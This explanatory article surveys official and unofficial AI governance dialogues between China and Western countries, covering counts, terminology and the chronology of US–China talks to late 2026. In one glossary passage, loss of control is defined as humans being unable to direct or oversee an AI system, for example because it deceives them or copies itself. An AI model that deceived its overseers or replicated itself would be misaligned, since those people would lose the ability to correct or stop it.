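# Dialogues on AI governance between China and Western countries

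## What counts as a China–West dialogue on AI?

Dialogues on AI governance between China and Western countries are meetings in which people from both sides discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and what governments, companies and scientists should do about them. Some are talks between governments. Others bring together former officials, scholars, scientists and company staff, and sometimes a few serving officials.

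In May 2024 an official and an unofficial dialogue took place at almost the same time. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May for the first talks between the two governments on AI, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold the previous November. Meanwhile, a group of American and Chinese experts met unofficially in Thailand. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who was interviewed beforehand for DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The Geneva talks made headlines, while the Thailand group asked DefenseScoop to publish nothing until its meeting was over. The group's American members hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI there. These experts had been meeting for years and were discussing technical details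 that a first official meeting could hardly reach, but nothing they agreed would bind either government.

### The three tracks

Diplomats call official talks Track 1 and unofficial ones Track 2, and use Track 1.5 for the mixture.

| | Who attends | Whom they speak for | What becomes public | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials, up to heads of state | Their governments | Each government's own summary, sometimes a joint statement | Commitments by the governments |
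| Track 1.5 | Outsiders together with some serving officials | Themselves; the officials usually come in a private capacity | Often a short notice or a list of proposals | Recommendations only |
| Track 2 | Former officials, scholars, scientists, company staff | Themselves | Anything from silence to a signed joint text | Recommendations, and wording that the participants themselves accept |

Only Track 1 dialogues, which are held between governments, can commit a state. In September 2026, for instance, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

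The public learns about Track 1 meetings mostly from readouts, the summaries that each government publishes. The two sides' readouts can differ even on whether AI came up, so relying on only one can mislead. When Xi met President Donald Trump in autumn 2025, Xi spoke of "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, while the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Yet Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), later wrote that both sides had stated after this meeting that they would continue to cooperate on AI. His essay is in the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He may have been referring to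 a different American statement.

Track 1.5 is the least clearly defined category. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes it as unofficial talks that involve some government officials. A recent example is the third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Representatives of Chinese government agencies and local authorities met with think tanks and with American participants, including the Asia Society, according to *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The series began in 2023 and puts forward proposals on politics, trade, technology and culture. The format is useful because officials take part in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas that their ministries remain free to disown.

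For Track 2, Guest and Williams use a standard definition from the diplomacy literature: "non-governmental, informal, and unofficial contacts and activities between private citizens" or groups of them. Such talks are usually off the record, but they can still produce public documents. In October 2025, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. The discussions stayed confidential, but the organisers published the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), with a list of the delegates. Such texts carry little authority. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), for example, was written by American experts for their Track 2 talks with CISS, and according to its introduction, none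 of the definitions is official and government policy will supersede them.

In practice the line between the tracks blurs, partly because participants in Track 2 talk to their governments. The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. A former senior official in the group told DefenseScoop that people like him could "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. He also recalled a remark by "a Chinese official" at one of these sessions, so the group may not have kept strictly to Track 2. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese academics tend to staff the government's advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts. A Chinese professor at a Track 2 meeting may therefore be closer to the state than an American professor there,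 although both attend as private individuals.

### Meetings, speeches and statements

"Western" here covers the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union and its member states, and partners such as Australia. The location of a meeting does not affect whether it counts, and organisers often choose neutral venues.

A standing dialogue is a series in which largely the same institutions meet repeatedly. The clearest example is between CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, by the count of Xiao and colleagues. Sun, in the same collection, says that the Geneva meeting made AI a "standing item" in talks between the two governments, but no second session followed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dated 3 September 2026, Xiao (2026) still gave May 2024 as the date of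 the last official AI dialogue and found it remarkable that more than two years had passed without another. As deputy director of CISS, Xiao Qian has little reason to understate such contact.

An agreement to hold a dialogue does not itself count as one. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but the Chinese side had not confirmed this timetable when AI Safety in China reported it.

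Speeches and joint statements are not dialogue, though they are easily mistaken for it because they often come out of the same events. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, gave a speech to many governments at the opening plenary about human control of AI and the representation of developing countries. China also signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. On 6 May 2024, during a state visit by Xi, China and France issued a joint statement on AI and global governance, in which they promised to deepen their discussions. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) records both events. A joint statement shows what wording two governments could accept on a given day. It may begin or end a series of talks, or stand alone.

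Some meetings cover AI along with other subjects, and whether they count as AI dialogues depends on how much of a meeting must be about AI. The Track 1.5 meeting of August 2026 had AI on its agenda alongside political trust and trade, and the digital economy dialogue also covered semiconductors.

### Why both sides want to talk and neither trusts it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced AI, and each worries about the other. Chinese leaders fear falling further behind, and Sheehan quotes a phrase that Chinese policy advisers often invoke, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Washington tries to preserve its lead partly through export controls, which here mainly means American limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. In November 2026 the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the best that China could buy under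 licence. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also for data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The case for dialogue starts with risks that cross borders. In her essay for the CISS collection, Xiao Qian names AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. She also describes a danger specific to rivals, that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. One remedy is confidence-building measures, modest steps such as notifications or exchanges of information that lower the risk of misunderstanding. Bessent gave a similar reason for official talks in November 2026. As summarized in The Straits Times' *US and China should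 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings.

Much of the distrust concerns what the other side might learn. Guest and Williams distinguish two fears. The first is that talks spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems. Sharing methods for making AI safer can do this, since a technique that makes a model easier to steer also makes it more useful, including to an army. The second is that participants reveal how advanced their country's AI is against their government's wishes. A confidence-building measure may disclose the same information, but with the government's approval. Another worry is espionage. The former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans,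 but said he did not mind because he wanted the Chinese government to get the message.

Chinese writers have their own complaint about American policy, which Xiao and colleagues describe as increasingly treating AI as a race to win and framing chip controls and investment limits as matters of national security. In official talks, these restrictions tend to crowd out discussion of the technology itself, according to a commentary on the website China-US Focus. The long-running CISS–Brookings talks have survived such periods because they rest on "mutual interest, not mutual trust," in the words of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

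### Terms that do not translate cleanly

Even willing participants can misunderstand each other. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that his group understood how differently the two sides defined autonomous weapons only after both had written down their definitions; where the Americans said "system", the Chinese word might be translated as "platform". CISS and Brookings therefore compile parallel glossaries. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at their February 2025 round in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them.

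Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Concordia AI, following the British summit of 2023, also includes narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. The boundary moves quickly. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT that Concordia AI gave as an example in May 2024, is now far out of date. In its 2026 talks with China, the Trump administration has preferred the term "superintelligence", or SI. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). SI here is a name for the technology and does not imply that any particular system surpasses human beings.

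Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase is common in these dialogues, but Müller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write about it at length seldom first establish what control is. The two glossaries show how widely even careful definitions can differ. For the American experts at Brookings, humans lose control when they cannot direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The legal scholar Li Qiang wrote the Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He says control is lost if either humans cannot effectively supervise the system and intervene, or the system fails to pursue the objectives they intended. Read literally, the second condition covers many ordinary malfunctions. Drawing on a Chinese governance framework,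 Li also includes terrorists using AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which English-speaking specialists would normally call misuse.

The largest difference in terminology concerns the word "safety". In English, AI safety concerns harm that AI systems cause, through accidents or misuse, while AI security concerns attacks on the systems, such as the theft of a model. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, as German does with *Sicherheit*. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 ("artificial intelligence *anquan*") can therefore mean AI safety, AI security or both. Concordia AI and Sheehan write "safety/security" where the context doesn't show which is meant. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding does the same in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a Chinese research institute's report in his newsletter ChinAI.

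The Chinese term also covers topics that neither English word normally does. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, which some Western researchers took as a sign that the two countries' developers now agreed on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville urges caution about this reading in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Ten of the 17 companies helped write the standards that China's internet regulator issued the following March. The standards list 31 risks that developers should guard against, and call for testing models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity. Colville infers that the companies meant much the same thing by the term in their pledge. This is plausible, though a company that helps write a censorship rule may also worry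 about catastrophic accidents.

In other documents, *anquan* seems closer to "safety". In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while a separate section covers the content that generative AI produces. From this placement, Sheehan concludes that the Party had large-scale dangers to the public in mind and that "safety" is the right translation there.

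## How many dialogues have there been, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Concordia AI keeps the main database of unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), it reported eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues focused on AI since 2022, two of them mainly about the safety and governance of frontier AI. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 dialogues across all subjects.

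AI was the focus of at most a fifth of the dialogues, because the eight include talks with any Western country, whereas the 40 are only between Americans and Chinese. The share would be exactly a fifth only if Americans took part in all eight. By the same reasoning, frontier AI safety was the main subject of at most one dialogue in twenty.

Concordia AI seems to have counted series rather than meetings. One of its eight dialogues is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in which leading computer scientists from China and the West draft joint statements. Concordia AI says that IDAIS had met twice, in October 2023 and March 2024. The talks between CISS and Brookings also suggest that it counted series, since they had reached their ninth round by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). Some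 of those rounds took place before 2022, but the later rounds, the two IDAIS meetings and the meetings in the other series would almost certainly have added up to more than eight.

The figure is also cumulative. It includes every series that met since 2022, including any that had stopped by May 2024. A later total on the same basis could not fall, even if half the dialogues had since ended.

Concordia AI also found that dialogues on AI increased during 2023, but the report gives no numbers by year. IDAIS was new that year, but it is unclear whether the rest of the increase came from other new series or from existing groups meeting more often.

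### Who attended and who was missing

Most participants were foreign-policy and military experts. Concordia AI found fewer academic scientists, company representatives, and specialists in related fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The report otherwise leaves out lethal autonomous weapons, but the database presumably includes talks on military AI because so many participants were military experts.

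Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, said much the same about attendance a month later. They warned that the imbalance could keep the talks focused on geopolitics and national security rather than technical questions. They list Concordia AI's analysis among their sources, so theirs is not an independent count. But Sun Chenghao had first-hand experience of such meetings as a member of the Chinese team in the talks with Brookings.

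That team's membership fits the finding. CISS named 17 people in April 2024. Most worked at institutes for international relations or security, and two were retired senior colonels. One ran an engineering laboratory, and none was listed with a company. By contrast, the conveners of IDAIS included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, and several people from Chinese industry came to its second meeting. Scientists were thus scarce across the dialogues as a whole, and the few dialogues on frontier safety were the most likely to include them.

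Biosecurity, one of the gaps, began to get more attention in 2024. In April the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, launched a forum on AI and biology, and INHR, another organiser of AI dialogues, added biology to its own series the same year. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, calls these the first discussions between China and the West on how AI affects biological risks. NTI's forum began a month before Concordia AI's earlier report described biosecurity experts as underrepresented, so the database may have stopped adding dialogues some time before that report came out.

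### From eight to twelve

In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI counted 12 "Track IIs" between China and the West. Compared with the eight counted in May 2024, this looks like growth of 50% in a little over two years.

The comparison is valid only if Concordia AI kept the same starting date and definition, and Kimmel mentions neither. The number 12 appears in a sentence about the two years since the last official meeting, so it might count only the series that met in those years, rather than all series since 2022. The phrase "Track IIs" may or may not include Track 1.5. The sentence is also about dialogues that had brought out risks to AI safety, so it might be better to compare the 12 with the two series on frontier safety than with the eight on AI in general. The countries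 covered also change, from experts in "the two countries" to "China and the West".

The figure of 12 may come from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, released on 14 July, two months before Kimmel's article. Concordia AI's review of 2024 named several dialogues but gave no total.

Other writers agree that the number has grown, but they do not say by how much. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues wrote in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (January 2025) that Track 2 dialogues had increased. A Chinese-language essay that CISS published in 2026 also mentions a growing number. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) says that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" under the second Trump administration. These statements may reflect separate knowledge of the field or all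 derive from the same database.

Some evidence suggests that the number of series has grown. Besides NTI's forum, a series of talks between Chinese and European experts began in 2024. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, had held four of these talks by the end of 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A rise from eight series to 12 would therefore be believable.

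The older series, however, have not sped up much. CISS and Brookings held nine rounds between October 2019 and February 2024 and five more by June 2026, or about one every six months in both periods. IDAIS met twice in 2024, in Beijing and Venice. China Focus's 2026 list of IDAIS meetings includes only two later sessions, in Shanghai and London. If there is more dialogue now than in early 2024, most of the increase must come from new series.

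Totals for a single series can also be confusing. China Focus reports 12 rounds of the CISS–Brookings talks, while Xiao and colleagues reported 14 by June of the same year, perhaps because the China Focus essay was written earlier. Readers could also easily confuse the China Focus figure with the "twelve" in ChinaTalk, which is apparently the number of separate dialogues, not the number of rounds in one.

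### The gap in the official record

Official talks are easier to count, since governments usually announce them. After meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the American and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI for about 28 months, until 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi visited Washington.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) called the gap in official American–Chinese dialogue a "two year freeze" while it was still going on. Britain, however, began a formal dialogue on AI with China in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Unofficial American–Chinese talks also continued. CISS and Brookings, for example, met in Munich in February 2025, although there was no official dialogue for their talks to inform.

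Even the length of this gap depends on what counts as dialogue. Formal meetings about AI were 28 months apart. If conversations between presidents count, the longest gap was no more than 18 months, from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, to May 2026, when Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing. It was shorter still if Xi's remark about AI to Trump in autumn 2025 counts. The 28-month figure is the better measure of whether officials were working through the risks together, because a sentence or two between presidents can set a direction but leaves no time for specialists to compare what they know.

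Counting from headlines gives yet another answer. Concordia AI's headline of 22 May 2026 used the word "launch", although Trump and Xi had only agreed to hold a dialogue. On 29 September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) used the word "begin" in *AISN #82*, a newsletter of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. By then the White House had named the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next meeting would be held by November, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Biden and Xi had already announced a dialogue in November 2023. Counted this way, dialogue began three times, but only two formal meetings had taken place by the end of September 2026.

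### What the counts miss

Some organisers keep their meetings quiet on purpose. In the CISS–Brookings talks, both sides "deliberately worked with discretion", partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues wrote that Track 2 dialogues had continued "quietly", on subjects from loss of control to AI-enabled cyberattacks. When CISS published the names of its team, it added that there were "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." The CISS–Brookings series is one of the best documented, so others may have left no public trace.

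Counts can omit dialogues that were reported late. CISS published its summary of the talks with Europeans in April 2026, months after the last of them and perhaps two years after the first. Somebody making a list in 2024 could easily have missed the series.

Every total is therefore a minimum, and how far it falls short can change from year to year. If organisers become more willing to publicise their work, perhaps because AI safety has become more respectable or because a funder wants to see results, the number of known dialogues will rise even if the actual number does not. Secrecy can also hide a real increase. Without some idea of how many dialogues remain unknown, nobody can tell how much of the apparent growth after 2022 came from greater publicity.

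Dialogues with broad agendas are also hard to count. Concordia AI counted dialogues "focused on AI", a rule that would probably exclude the China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue of August 2026. The digital economy dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is harder to classify, because it covers semiconductors and data, which matter a great deal to AI. A looser rule would include both, along with an unknown number of the 40 or more general dialogues that existed in 2024. Under that rule, the total would also tend to rise as existing dialogues on trade, health and defence began to discuss AI, even if no new dialogues were founded.

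Concordia AI, a social enterprise, also takes part in the field that it measures. It hosted forums on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, and has written research with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, according to China Focus. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the first edition of the report at the British summit of 2023. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from the organisation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026.

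This is partly an advantage, since an organisation with so many contacts hears of meetings that an outsider would miss. But Concordia AI also promotes international cooperation on frontier AI safety, and its finding that few dialogues covered this subject supports the case for more of them. There is no sign that it distorted the numbers. Bias is more likely to affect the judgments behind them, such as whether a dialogue was about frontier safety or AI in general. Concordia AI would also have to decide whether to count its own visit to OpenAI, for example, since a private Chinese organisation discussing AI risks with an American company's staff fits the usual definition of Track 2. It would probably leave out a single briefing, but another researcher might include it.

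### One year counted three ways

The year 2024 is a good one for testing the counts, because several sources give details of its meetings. The table counts that year's meetings under three rules. The first counts each unofficial series on AI once, as Concordia AI seems to do. The second counts every known session of those series. The third adds official meetings and leaders' meetings at which AI was one subject among others.

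| Known meetings in 2024 | Unofficial series on AI | Sessions of those series | All meetings with AI on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISS–Brookings, Munich, February | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IDAIS, Beijing in March and Venice in September | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTI's forum on AI and biology, April | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Military AI group, Thailand, May | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| INHR's series, date not known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, with Europeans | 1 | 1 | 1 |
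| Official US–China talks, Geneva, 14 May | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Xi's state visit to France, May | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Biden and Xi, November | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **10** |

A count of only formal, official talks between the US and China would include one meeting, in Geneva. A count limited to the two countries would leave out the French visit and the talks with Europeans. IDAIS could be counted either way, because Canadians are among its leaders.

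Several entries are uncertain. The four meetings between Chinese and European experts took place across 2024 and 2025, so one to three of them were in 2024, but the table includes only one. CISS and Brookings probably met again later in the year, given how often they usually meet. But the INHR session and the Thailand meeting could be the same event, which would lower every total by one. The table also counts the French visit, even though no separate talks on AI are known to have taken place during it.

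The columns cover the same year, but the total goes from six to ten. That difference of four is as large as the rise from Concordia AI's count of eight dialogues in 2024 to the 12 that Kimmel cited in 2026.

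## What have the American and Chinese governments said to each other about AI?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had held two formal meetings on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents had also raised the subject at six summits, though only the Chinese side reported this for one of them. Nearly everything the two governments have agreed on about AI came out of the summits. The formal meetings helped prepare some of these agreements, but neither meeting produced a joint statement.

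The last column of the table shows what rests on one government's word.

| Meeting | Both governments reported | Only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, San Francisco, November 2023 | An agreement to hold talks on AI | – |
| Officials, Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A constructive exchange of views | US: concern about misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
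| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Trump and Xi, Busan, 30 October 2025 | Nothing about AI | China: "good prospects for cooperation" in AI |
| Trump and Xi, Beijing, May 2026 | A discussion of AI and a plan for official talks | US: the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors |
| Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, New York, 20 September 2026 | Talks on AI alongside trade | China: this was the "first" AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
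| Trump and Xi, Washington, late September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | US: an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | A discussion of AI | US: humans must stay involved in military decisions. China: Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in November 2023 at the summit of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting. It ended without decisions or a joint statement, as observers had expected, but both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

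The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, although other agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI. The ministries of science and industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator took part in a supporting role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which reports these details, infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, while Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as talks on climate had done. The inference is plausible, but a foreign ministry might well lead a first meeting with a rival whatever the subject.

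The American government called the meeting "candid and constructive", and the Chinese government called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats usually use "candid" to signal open disagreement, and each side did bring a complaint.

The United States complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The readout gave no details, but Geopolitechs guesses that this meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, including the export controls on chips. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegation tried to get these controls reversed and proposed joint research and development projects instead. American officials were unlikely to agree to either, since the controls exist to keep China from getting technology with military uses, and joint research could give it the same knowledge.

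They also disagreed about who should govern AI internationally. China wanted the United Nations to play the central role, with rules and standards based on "broad consensus" rather than the wishes of a few countries. The Americans did not endorse a central role for the UN. They spoke of building "global consensus" but avoided the words "rules" and "standards". This disagreement has lasted through every later meeting, under two American presidents.

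Three weeks after Geneva, Nathaniel Fick, then the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States wanted to continue the talks. He suggested the governments could tell each other how they were aligning frontier AI systems with human values. An earlier Geopolitechs article reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a second session, but they never held it.

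### The nuclear statement, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the APEC summit in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's summary made the same point. This is still the most specific commitment about AI that both governments have put in writing at the presidential level.

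The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and rules out leaving that decision to a machine. Either country can still use AI to detect an incoming missile, analyse intelligence, suggest targets or advise the person who decides. A president who had four minutes to act on a warning from an AI system would still count as being in control under the statement, even without time to check the warning. The statement does not cover conventional weapons, and gives neither country a way to check that the other is complying.

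Chinese experts have pointed to the same gap. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua University scholar, said before the 2026 Beijing summit that a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications would be unrealistic. He proposed that the two countries agree on mutually acceptable "red lines" within those systems and bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, according to Concordia AI.

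Concordia AI also says the Geneva meeting "produced" the nuclear statement, which may be too strong. The meeting left no joint text that could show a link, and six months of other diplomacy took place between Geneva and Lima. But the meeting brought together officials from the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry who would normally prepare the wording for such a summit, so it may have helped.

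By June 2024, China had declined to sign a broader American text on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to China-US Focus. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by then.

### The gap, and one remark in Busan

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his government showed little interest in official talks on AI safety, though many people had expected him to restart them. According to Geopolitechs, the government's real negotiations with China on AI were about chips and computing power.

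The two governments set out their positions at the same UN Security Council session in September 2025, though they were addressing the Council and not each other. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI should always remain under human control. He called on major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to cooperate against terrorists' misuse of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to exert "centralized control and global governance of AI". AI Safety in China reported both speeches.

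Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the Chinese account alone, Xi brought up cooperation on AI, but he did not elaborate. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), published on 1 November, described the result as a "trade and economic deal". The first Chinese commitments it listed concerned fentanyl, rare earths and retaliation against American semiconductor companies.

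The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have made the remark in passing, and American officials may have left it out because it led to nothing. AI Safety in China suggested at the time that he might be signalling an interest in resuming the dialogue last held in Geneva. That reading seems more plausible now, because Beijing agreed to official talks at the next summit.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. This time both sides confirmed, in very different ways, that the presidents had discussed AI.

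On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, formally announced that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He described the dialogue's purpose only in general terms, saying that the two countries, as leading AI powers, should promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the benefit of humanity.

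The American government relied on television interviews to discuss an AI dialogue publicly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit, dated 17 May, opened with business and the economy. According to Geopolitechs, which published extracts from the interviews, the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue when Guo spoke two days later.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI, but he spent much of his answer on America's lead. Asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he replied, "That could be." He then left his policy unclear, saying that it was hard to set up guardrails with a competitor and, a moment later, that "we want to have some guardrails".

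Bessent was clearer in an interview with CNBC, saying that the "two AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. He later named the planned talks on AI protocols as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

The American aim was therefore much narrower than the Chinese one. Both governments have an interest in keeping models away from terrorists and criminals, and doing so requires neither to restrain itself. Guo's formula could cover almost anything, including the development of AI, which in Chinese diplomacy often means access to technology. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had emphasized safety more. According to Concordia AI, he called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that the two countries should "check brakes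 before setting off".

The talks began later than Bessent had forecast. In late July, Reuters reported, citing five unnamed sources, that the two sides were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent was to lead the American delegation, but the governments had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda, according to a summary of the report by Quartz (2026). Neither government had announced the talks.

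Beijing remained guarded until shortly before the talks. On 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports of an AI dialogue within weeks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

### New York, 20 September 2026

The talks took place on a Sunday at the Manhattan headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic relations with the United States. According to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the top item on a crowded agenda was a trade truce that would expire on 10 November, and the Americans also wanted China to supply more rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals.

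The same day, the officials also discussed setting up a channel for communicating concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

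Afterwards Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", but the phrase referred to the economic and trade consultations as a whole, and Chinese officials use it for most such rounds. Neither side published a separate summary of the talks on AI.

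These talks seem to have been short. In early October, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian cited an unnamed person involved in the negotiations for China, who said that time had been very tight in New York, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Other reports of the agenda make this claim credible.

The negotiators seem not to have discussed export controls on chips, the subject that had divided the two sides in Geneva. On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said they had discussed earlier agreements, tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, an extension of the truce, and AI. His list did not include export controls. Leaving them out would have made it easier to talk about incidents, since neither side had to win the argument over chips first. That argument came back within two months.

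#### Why Beijing called it the "first" dialogue

He Yadong said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes this qualification in full, but its headline leaves it out, so someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that there had been no earlier talks in Geneva.

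The statement is correct with the qualification. The mechanism is the series of trade negotiations that He Lifeng leads for China. The New York meeting was the eighth round, and AI had not been a subject of its own in the first seven. The Geneva talks belonged to a different process, led by the foreign ministry. American reports also used the word "first", but in a different sense. For example, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

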